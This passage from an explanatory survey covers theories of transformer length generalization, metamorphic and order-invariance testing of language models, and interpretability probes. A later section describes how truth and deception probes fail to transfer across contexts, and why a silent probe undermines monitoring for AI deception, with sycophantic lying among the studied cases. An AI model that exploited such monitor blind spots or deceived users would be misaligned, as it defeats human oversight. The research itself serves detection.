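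The result concerns the worst case, and many programs are far easier. For majority and other programs without nested counts, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier bound on the required length that grows only as the square of the largest constant in the program. They also prove that the required length is at most exponential in the size of the program for transformers that round all numbers to a fixed precision, including inside attention. These transformers can count only up to a threshold. Exponential length can be necessary even for them. For example, the number in "exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes only 20 binary digits to write, but a string needs at least a million symbols to distinguish this rule from one that rejects everything.

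The number of training strings matters too. A training set with every string up to an exponential length would contain a doubly exponential number of strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that strings with a short compressed description, such as "a repeated 1,000,000 times", are enough, which reduces the number to exponential.

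This helps explain an apparent counterexample to the C-RASP theory, in which transformers fail to generalize on parity for strings with at most 50 a's even though a program for it exists. The program has to list the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, so its size grows in proportion to the limit k, and the bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially in k. The program for "more than k a's" needs only the binary digits of k, so its bound is polynomial in k, and transformers generalized almost perfectly on that task. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that restricted parity needs so many examples.

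### A few long strings can be better than many short ones

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the error in terms of the number and length of the training strings. They study fixed-precision transformers, mostly without positional encodings. Such a transformer passes through a limited chain of states and never returns to one it has left. For example, if the task is to check whether every letter of the alphabet has appeared, the state is the set of letters seen so far, which can only grow.

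Let C be an upper bound on the number of moves in the longest chain. With an alphabet of s letters, a random letter causes a move with probability at least 1/s until the chain ends. For N random training strings of up to K letters, the error on longer strings is then at most

constant / (N × P(at least C successes in K trials)),

where each trial succeeds with probability 1/s. If K is less than C, the probability is zero and there is no guarantee for any N. With s = 2 and C = 10, it is 1/1,024 for K = 10 but 0.59 for K = 20. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings required by the bound by a factor of about 600, and the total number of letters by about 300. Making the strings longer still brings little further benefit, since the probability cannot exceed 1.

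Experiments on three families of tasks, with test inputs five times as long as the training inputs, showed the same kind of tradeoff. The constants in the bounds are too large to give realistic figures for a particular model. The bounds also don't cover the majority function, which fixed-precision transformers cannot compute for every input length.

### Seven theories and what transformers learned

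Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. They applied each theory to tasks including majority, parity, binary addition, retrieving the item at a given position, matching brackets and finding paths in graphs. Then they ran three sets of experiments:

- **Same size.** They trained small transformers on inputs of one size, from 8 to 256, and tested them on new inputs of that size.
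- **Longer inputs.** They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256, eight times the longest training input. They tried three model sizes with nine positional encodings, and five training runs for each combination.
- **Pretrained models.** They gave five older language models, including GPT-5, written instructions and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off, and tested sizes up to 128.

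A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90% or more at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores 0% for most tasks. For longer inputs, the same trained model also had to reach 90% at every smaller size. The table shows how many predictions were correct. The last row, calculated from the published results, shows how many would be correct if every task were predicted to be hard.

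| Theory | What it models | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Pretrained models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | attention to a single earlier position | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus gates that compare a weighted sum with a threshold | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | prefix counts | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | machines exchanging messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
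| BAPO | limited information flow from earlier to later tokens | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | how many single-bit changes alter the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| none | every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP has the highest total in each column, although Sensitivity applies to only some of the tasks. On longer inputs, C-RASP is the only theory covering all 16 tasks that does better than labeling every task as hard. For pretrained models, no theory does better than this baseline.

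In the combined published results for longer inputs, predictions that a task would be hard were correct more often (27 of 34) than predictions that a task would be easy (33 of 68). A prediction that a task is easy often rests on a hand-designed transformer that training may never produce. When the prediction is based on TC⁰, it means only that the theory does not rule the task out.

Some predictions of difficulty were wrong, however. Small transformers generalized on majority, which is hard under Star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO because they model attention as selecting a few positions instead of averaging over many. C-RASP's prediction was also wrong for *one-hop induction*, where the model must output the symbol that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. For example, the answer for c a b d a is b. This requires attention that depends on content, whereas C-RASP gives all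 earlier positions equal weight. Five of the 27 combinations of model size and encoding generalized to size 256 on this task. The transformers learned to chain two such lookups only at size 8 and never learned to chain three.

A theory can also predict a failure correctly but explain it wrongly. Star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP classify parity as hard because they cannot express it, but the transformers failed to learn it even at the training length. With 65,536 training examples of size 8, they reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on the training data, even though there are just 256 different eight-bit strings. Altabaa and colleagues think Sensitivity comes closest to the real reason. Changing any bit changes the parity, and earlier work showed that such functions correspond to sharp, isolated minima of the loss, which are hard to find during training.

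When training supplied only the final answer, the transformers also failed to learn to check whether a graph contains a given connection. When the question came first and every listed connection had its own label, one combination generalized to size 256.

The best positional encoding varied by task. Encodings of the distance between tokens worked for one-hop induction, and fixed sinusoidal encodings worked for retrieving an item from the first 20 positions. For brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, only a model with no positional encoding and a marker at the start succeeded, in one of five runs. C-RASP correctly classifies this task as easy, since a program can count opening and closing brackets, but it does not predict which encoding will allow training to find the solution.

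Pretrained models succeeded on different tasks than small transformers did. At size 128, they reliably solved only two of the graded tasks: checking whether all bits are 1, and finding a connection in a graph, which small transformers had failed to learn from final answers alone. They failed on majority and on retrieval by position, both of which small transformers learned. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5 solved most tasks up to size 128, though exceptions included binary addition and brackets. The seven theories cover only a single pass through the network, so they don't apply to answers that follow a chain of intermediate steps.

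## Do language models answer alike when only wording or order changes?

Adding a space to a question, replacing a word with a synonym or reordering the answer options should not change a language model's answer. If it does, at least one of the answers is wrong, so a tester can find errors without knowing the right answer.

### Testing without an answer key

Software testers have used this idea since 1998, when Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced *metamorphic testing*. It relies on *metamorphic relations*, which link a change of input to an expected change of output. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model received a one-sentence text that calls the area where a glacier forms a "cirque". Asked which features glaciers form, according to this text alone, it answered "unknown". When the researchers added random spaces, it answered "cirque".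 A tester who didn't know that "unknown" was right could still tell from the disagreement that the model had made an error.

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same idea to language software in *CheckList*, a method for testing how a model behaves. Its *invariance tests* change a text in ways that should not affect the answer and count how often the answer changes.

Equivariance is a metamorphic relation in which changing the input from x to gx must change the output from f(x) to ρ(g)f(x). Other metamorphic relations involve irreversible changes, such as deleting an irrelevant sentence. Some specify only the direction in which the output should change. For example, adding praise to a review should make its sentiment score more positive. A relation can also link three inputs. If text 1 implies text 2 and text 2 implies text 3, a model should not find that text 1 contradicts text 3.

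Whether a change in wording should affect the output depends on the task. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of replacing "good" with "excellent" in a sentence about a film. The label "positive" should stay the same, but if the model gives a numerical score instead, the stronger word may rightly raise it.

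### Real errors and false alarms

For a larger study, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers. They implemented 36 of them, including typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences, and ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%). The rate also depended on the task:

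| Task | Tests that violated the relation |
|---|---|
| answering questions about a text | 12% |
| judging whether one sentence follows from another | 17% |
| rating how positive a text is | 25% |
| naming the relation between two people or things | 32% |

The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors by the model. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the meaning too much or too little. For example, one automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a model could reasonably fail to understand. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers, which could treat "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, although both are correct.

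Multiplying 18% by 62% suggests a real error rate of about 11%. This is rough because the hand-checked sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation.

Cho and colleagues also reran about 99,000 violating tests nine times each, and only 28% violated the relation in all ten runs. Repetition helps identify random variation but does not remove false alarms, because a rewording that changes the meaning changes it in every run. Among the hand-checked cases, 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty rewordings recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors.

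Comparing the results with an answer key shows that metamorphic tests and ordinary benchmarks catch different errors. In about 27% of tests, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong, so metamorphic testing missed the error. In about 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, usually because the model answered the changed version incorrectly. An ordinary benchmark would have missed those errors because it contains only the original question.

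### Longer problems in several versions

De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven models 19 problems from science, mathematics and economics. They also gave the models versions of each problem that paraphrased it, reordered its facts, made it longer or shorter, or presented it as an academic or business task. The researchers describe the models as agents, but each one only wrote out a solution. A program scored each solution's similarity to a reference solution, and a response counted as stable if a new version changed this score by less than 0.05. The share of stable responses ranged from 27.0% for gpt-oss-20b to 79.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

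De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are often more fragile, but their stability rates are mixed. The larger model was less stable in the Qwen3 family, but more stable in the Hermes 4 family (67.1% against 50.7%) and the gpt-oss family (64.5% against 27.0%). The evidence for any ranking of models is also weak, because each model answered each version only once, with settings that make answers vary at random. Some scores would have changed even with identical wording. The similarity score can also miss differences, since two solutions may use nearly the same words but end with different numbers. The largest drop came from a version that added a contrast with another scenario, which the researchers admit does not strictly preserve the meaning.

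In a larger comparison, *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of solved examples. It estimated how reliably a single combination shows which questions are hard for a model, with results ranging from 0.04 to 0.65, where 1 is perfectly reliable. The questions a model gets right under one prompt are therefore a limited guide to those it gets right under another.

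### Moving the right answer

*Position bias* means that a model's answer or accuracy depends on where an item appears in the prompt. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it by making four copies of every question in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn (56,168 test items in total). The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions. "Reasoning" here means that the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

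| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Reasoning | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had by far the largest difference, 56.9 points, when the prompt included five solved examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such examples can add bias, for instance if their correct answers fall on some letters more often than others. Size alone does not explain the pattern, since Qwen3-235B did worse than Qwen3-32B in every column except one. Reasoning reduced the difference for most models, but GPT-5.2 had its largest difference when it reasoned with five examples.

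The bias was often stronger outside English. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2's difference was 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B's difference was 29.5 points in Arabic but only 2.6 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's difference did not exceed 3.4 points in any of the five languages.

Li and colleagues also tested models that write a long chain of reasoning before answering. In this mode, the earlier DeepSeek V3.2 showed less position bias, while V4 already had little bias to remove. They conclude that such models are nearly immune to position bias, but their evidence comes from only these two models, both made by one company.

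Position matters less when a model looks for information in documents. Li and colleagues placed the only document containing the answer at five different positions among 20. Averaged over all models and four languages, accuracy varied by 4.1 points across positions. For GPT-5.2, it varied by 2.2 points. Most models did best when the document came first or last. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

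Li and colleagues did not test the models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.2, such as GPT-6 Astra. Results for open-weight models suggest that sensitivity to order declines as accuracy improves. Ok and colleagues tested 41 such models on 12 benchmarks and found that the more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the fewer questions it generally answered differently when the options moved (a rank correlation of −0.95).

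### Equal accuracy can hide changing answers

A model can have the same accuracy at every position and still change its answers. Suppose it answers four questions, each with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn:

| Question | Right answer at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | wrong |
| 2 | correct | correct | wrong | correct |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
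| 4 | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Li and colleagues' measure would be zero here, although moving the options changes the model's answer to every question. Testers detect this with the *flip rate*, the share of questions for which the chosen option, identified by its text rather than its letter, changes between orders. In this example the flip rate is 100%, the highest possible at 75% accuracy by the counting argument in the first section.

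In practice, a model's accuracy can stay nearly constant while its individual answers change. Hanna and Feng tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU and found that its accuracy hardly depended on the position of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points across positions. Yet it changed its answer on 22.5% of the questions. Asking Llama-3.1-8B for reasoning reduced the standard deviation from 5.56 points to 0.81, but the model still changed its answer on 53% of the questions, compared with 55% without reasoning. Equal accuracy in Li and colleagues' reasoning models therefore does not prove that their individual answers were stable.

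Reasoning reduced flips in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 13%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the opposite for a 9-billion-parameter model, whose flip rate fell from 40–67% to 18–27% when they switched its reasoning off. But their setup allowed only 32 tokens, which leaves little room to reason.

Ok and colleagues point out that the accuracies under any two of the tested orders can differ by at most the flip rate. A question whose answer never changes is either right in every order or wrong in every order, so it cannot contribute to the difference.

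They also show how flips relate to a model's preference for certain letters. Suppose a tester asks every question once for each rotation of its options. If the model always chooses the same option, it chooses each letter exactly once, so only questions with changing answers can make the letter counts uneven. This gives

unevenness over all questions = flip rate × unevenness over the questions that flip,

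where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A flip rate of 40% with an unevenness of 0.05 gives the same overall score, 0.02, as a flip rate of 10% with an unevenness of 0.20. The first model changes its answers often without strongly favouring any letter, while the second rarely changes them but strongly favours one or more letters when it does.

Flip rates are comparable only if the testers used similar sets of orders. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-0.6B with eight orders. Two orders gave different answers 42% of the time on average, but the answers to 77% of the questions changed at least once across all eight. A test with too few orders can therefore miss many unstable questions. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) studied Laya, the model from the first section's example, and found that two random orders revealed only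 56% of the unstable five-option questions. As with any random test, the result also applies only to the kinds of questions in the sample.

Order matters most when a model is uncertain. Khan and L divided questions into three equal groups by Laya's confidence, and the flip rates were 54%, 16% and 8% from least to most confident. Flips also become more common with more options. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), the flip rate of a method called AnyJev rose from below 1% with two options to more than 10% with twenty. Order mostly affected the choice among the few options the model ranked highest. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports that the effect grows over a series of decisions.

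### Right once or right every time

A stricter test counts a question as correct only if the model answers several variants of it correctly. Scores are lower on this test than on a single try, but the variants may not be the cause, because answering more times also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), even if all five prompts were identical. Measuring the effect of the variants therefore requires a comparison with an equal number of repetitions of the original question.

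Repetition alone can reveal differences between current models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave two OpenAI models the same 25 solvable engineering problems three times. Their first-run scores were too close to separate them clearly, but GPT-6 Astra solved every problem all three times, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 all three times.

### Averaging over orders

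The simplest remedy is the group-averaged prediction described earlier. The user runs the model on several orders of the options and averages the probabilities for each option's text. Averaging over every order removes all dependence on order, but four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. Most users therefore average only over rotations of the list, which takes one run per option. The result does not change when the list is rotated, but it can still change under other reorderings, such as reversal.

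Khan and colleagues measured how much this helps two small models on four-option questions. Averaging over the four rotations of the option list raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 67.4% to 71.2%. To measure the remaining sensitivity to order, they compared this average with one over the four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages led to different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one, about half the rates for single orders (42% and 28%).

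The gain can be much smaller. For Laya, a confidence-weighted vote over orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7% and took 4.1 times as much computation. Most of Laya's errors were the same in every order, so voting could not correct them.

A method that needs less computation estimates how strongly the model prefers each letter and divides its probabilities by that preference. Ok and colleagues compared this with combining each order with its reverse. Both methods roughly halved the effect of the right answer's position on accuracy. But combining the two orders stabilized about a third of the questions whose answers had flipped, while correcting for the letters stabilized almost none. Measuring only accuracy by position would have missed this difference.

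### Attention that ignores order

Building order invariance into the model avoids the repeated runs. Hanna and Feng describe *Set-Based Prompting*, a 2024 method that changes the model's attention and positional encoding so that the order of the options cannot affect the output. The method usually changed accuracy no more than reordering an ordinary prompt did.

Khan and L tested a similar design, in which every option starts at the same position number and the options cannot attend to one another. A model trained on the ordinary layout needs more training to use this one, so they trained Laya further on 2,818 examples. They trained two other versions on the same examples with the ordinary layout, one with the options in a fixed order and one with them shuffled. The last column of the table comes from a test with twelve identical option descriptions. It gives the model's probability of choosing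 the position it was most likely to choose, divided by its probability for the least likely position, so 1 means no preference.

| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Accuracy | Preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| as released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
| further training, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 |
| further training, shuffled order | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 |
| further training, order-independent layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 |

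Further training alone more than halved the flip rate, probably because the model learned to rely more on the content of the options. Shuffling seems to have helped too, but this is less certain. Over several training runs, the flip rate was 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and 8.6% to 13.8% without it. The shuffled version also still clearly favored certain positions when the options gave it no other basis for choosing. The order-independent layout nearly eliminated flips with almost no loss of accuracy. However, another language model generated all the questions and answers, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model.

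Separating options completely has larger drawbacks. Hanna and Feng had models score each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, then took the highest-scoring option as the answer. Order cannot affect the scores, but many options tied. On MMLU, the rule for breaking ties decided whether the answer was correct for 4.9% of questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. The models also did poorly on questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense in isolation.

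### Rewarding consistent answers

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) modified GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. GRPO treats the same question with its options reordered as a separate prompt.

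Suppose a model has to pick the better of two texts but always picks the first. When the better text comes first, all its answers are right, and when it comes second, all are wrong. No answer is better than the average for its own prompt, so GRPO learns nothing from either order. Permutation-aware GRPO instead compares all the answers across both orders, using

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

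With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Right answers therefore get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so training now discourages the model from picking the first text when it is the worse one.

The method also adds a consistency reward. For two texts, this is +1 if the choices in the two orders match and −1 if they don't. Four-option questions are presented in five orders, and an answer gets +1 if it agrees with the most common choice and −1 otherwise. This can reward agreement on a wrong answer. Ignoring small rewards for length and format, a wrong answer (−1) that matches the majority (+1) gets a total of 0, the same as a right answer (+1) that differs from the majority (−1).

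The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, where the model judges which of two responses is better. Consistency is the share of pairs for which it makes the same choice in both orders.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 59.6% | 25.2% |
| ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| permutation-aware GRPO | 77.6% | 88.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, and the new method added 7.4 points of consistency. The larger Qwen3-32B started at 83.4%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 90.6%, and the new method added only 1.0 point more.

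Unlike averaging, this training requires no extra runs when people use the model, but it doesn't guarantee consistent answers. On JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons, the trained Llama model was consistent for 79.0% of pairs when only the labels changed, but for 45.5% when only the order changed. The method also needs a fixed list of options. It is much harder to decide whether two long free-form answers mean the same thing.

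## Do the internal parts of a language model keep their role across contexts?

Besides testing final answers, researchers look inside language models and label the parts they find, hoping that each part does the same job wherever it is active. They mainly study four kinds of part:

- A *neuron* is a single number that a layer computes at each position in the text.
- A *direction* is a weighted sum of a layer's numbers. A *linear probe* learns the weights from labelled examples, for instance so that the sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
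- A *sparse-autoencoder feature* is an entry in a large dictionary of directions. A separate network, the sparse autoencoder, learns the dictionary by rebuilding a layer's activity from a few entries at a time.
- A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task.

Each label comes from a particular set of texts and may not hold on others.

### A neuron with several meanings

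Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron can appear to have different roles in different datasets. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

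Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the lists of random sentences. A clear pattern is therefore little evidence that a neuron stands for a concept. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster differs between datasets. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

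### Testing a label in a new context

Unlike an image and its rotated copy, texts from different contexts are not linked by a known transformation, so testers make other comparisons:

- They train a probe in one context and score it in every other. The results form a *transfer table*, with a row for each training context and a column for each test context.
- They train a separate probe in each context and compare the directions.
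- They remove or strengthen a part's activity, or replace it with activity from another prompt, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

The usual score for a truth probe is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

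### Truth probes

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. But the scores fell to about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophancy, where the model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. In the other, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectations and counted as the lie. On this second kind, a probe for literal truth would score 0 and a probe for honesty towards the user would score 1, so a score near 0.5 fits neither kind of probe.

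A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The model therefore has a direction that works in all these contexts, but training a probe in one context does not find it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. The 100 directions along which the training data vary most alone contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses in every other dataset. In both cases, getting a probe to work in a new context requires labelled examples from that context.

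Much smaller changes can also make a probe fail. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but those from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 on negated statements. A direction that encodes only whether the city and country match would produce this reversal. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

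Harder tasks also made probes fail at later layers. A probe trained on statements that count cities in a list of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. But a probe trained on one-step arithmetic, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on simple factual statements, and 1.0 when the prompt asked the model to assess correctness.

Transfer scores need a baseline, because wording alone can produce right or wrong predictions. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides one by training a classifier on word patterns, without access to the model. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, this classifier got almost everything wrong. Published probes were right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B (guessing would give 50%). The difference between the two models fits a hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*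 (2025) that transfer depends more on the model than on the probe.

### Perpendicular directions can give similar scores

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes from different tasks mostly point in nearly perpendicular directions, and that transfer succeeds only between aligned ones. It concludes that models have no universal direction for truth. Ying and colleagues object that ordinary angles count every dimension equally, even those in which the activations hardly vary. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they instead compute

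similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

For example, suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with variances of 9 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their similarity by this measure is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because both rely mostly on the first activation. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Perpendicular probes are therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth differently in the two contexts.

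### Deception probes

Transfer was much worse in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026). The study used three sets of lies: false answers that the prompt requested, lies told while playing a character, and answers that contradicted the model's estimated belief. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma 3 27B.

| Trained on | Requested lies | Role-play | Contradicted belief |
|---|---|---|---|
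| requested lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| contradicted belief | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

An ordinary test covers only the diagonal, where every probe scores perfectly. The 0.147 means that in 85% of comparisons between a lie and an honest answer, the probe gave the honest answer the higher deception score. Greater model size did not help, since the role-play probe had scored 0.854 on contradicted beliefs in the 4B version. Reading the activations at the layer that worked best for the target set did not fix the transfer either.

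The probes may have learned to detect the instruction to lie rather than lying itself. In the first set, 29% to 41% of the supposed lies were correct answers that the model gave despite being told to lie. In the two models checked, the probe detected these correct answers as accurately as it detected real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both.

Some of the fragility comes from narrow training data. In the 27B model, probes trained on plain answers did no better than chance on answers in styles such as pirate talk or slang. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average score on four other styles to 0.98.

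Deception probes have transferred best across languages. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But *Rift* elicits lies through instructions, so its probe may be detecting the instructions too.

Probes for grammar behave less uniformly across languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested a probe for subject–verb agreement on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages, and accuracy was lower the less alike the two languages were (a correlation of −0.66). *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on English also worked on languages as distant as Japanese and Chinese, but probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

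### Why a silent probe is a problem for monitoring

A developer might run a deception probe on every response and alert a person when the score is high. If the probe stops working in a new context, it may produce no alerts, just as it would if the model were honest. To distinguish the two cases, the developer has to test the probe on known lies from that context.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses what internal structure a model needs for a deception detector to work. In the easiest case, the model has a feature that must activate whenever it deceives. In a harder case, the model only looks up stored responses in a huge table, and different lies may have no internal state in common.

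Using several specialized probes only partly solves the problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) matched probes to 16 types of deception, but the matched probe was among the best three for only eight of those types. Many probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well, which suggests that they partly share a signal. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data available, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

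Further training of the model can also weaken transfer. Probes for factual and other basic truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, as they did with BERT's neurons. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether the feature also responds to new texts of the same kind. A language model writes ten texts similar to those known to activate the feature, and the score is the share of the new texts that also activate it. Some features with clear meanings had low scores, so the concept may be present in a text even when the feature is inactive.

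A feature can also be active in a new context without having the expected effect there. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2. They used four settings with different combinations of source, target and prompt language, and found 22 features that were frequently active in all four. They then doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero. If a feature starts translations, doubling its activity should improve them and setting it to zero should harm them.

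Only one of the 22 features did so consistently. Doubling it improved translation quality in all 23 language settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points on COMET, an automatic quality score, and removing it reduced quality in all 23. Some of these settings involved no English. The result was nearly the same in Gemma 3, where one feature out of 22 was consistent, although it had no clear effect in one of the 23 settings. Such features are good evidence that a part can keep its role across languages, but frequent activity was a poor way to find them.

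A part can also keep its role while its effect on the output varies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Of the 239 features they selected for tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt, only three changed the scores in one consistent direction. Among features linked to the countries of cities, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did so.

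Yet the features chosen for these prompt-based tasks mattered. Removing nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps with copying should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so testing for a constant effect tests for invariance when the task requires equivariance. This explanation is weaker for fixed facts, although even then the prompt's wording can determine which alternatives gain when a feature is removed.

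### Circuits under changed tasks and prompts

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that models reuse circuits. It compares the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must name the recipient, Matthew. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must name the colour of one. The two circuits combined contain 32 attention heads (units that move information between positions), 25 of which (78%) belong to both.

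Three heads that suppress wrong names in the first task were also active in the second, but they spread their suppression over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues made these three heads and one other act as they do in the first task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads could therefore play the same role in both tasks, but did not do so reliably without this intervention.

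Later work found much less overlap even within one task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traced circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, using sentences built from different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, a change based on a circuit from another sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones.

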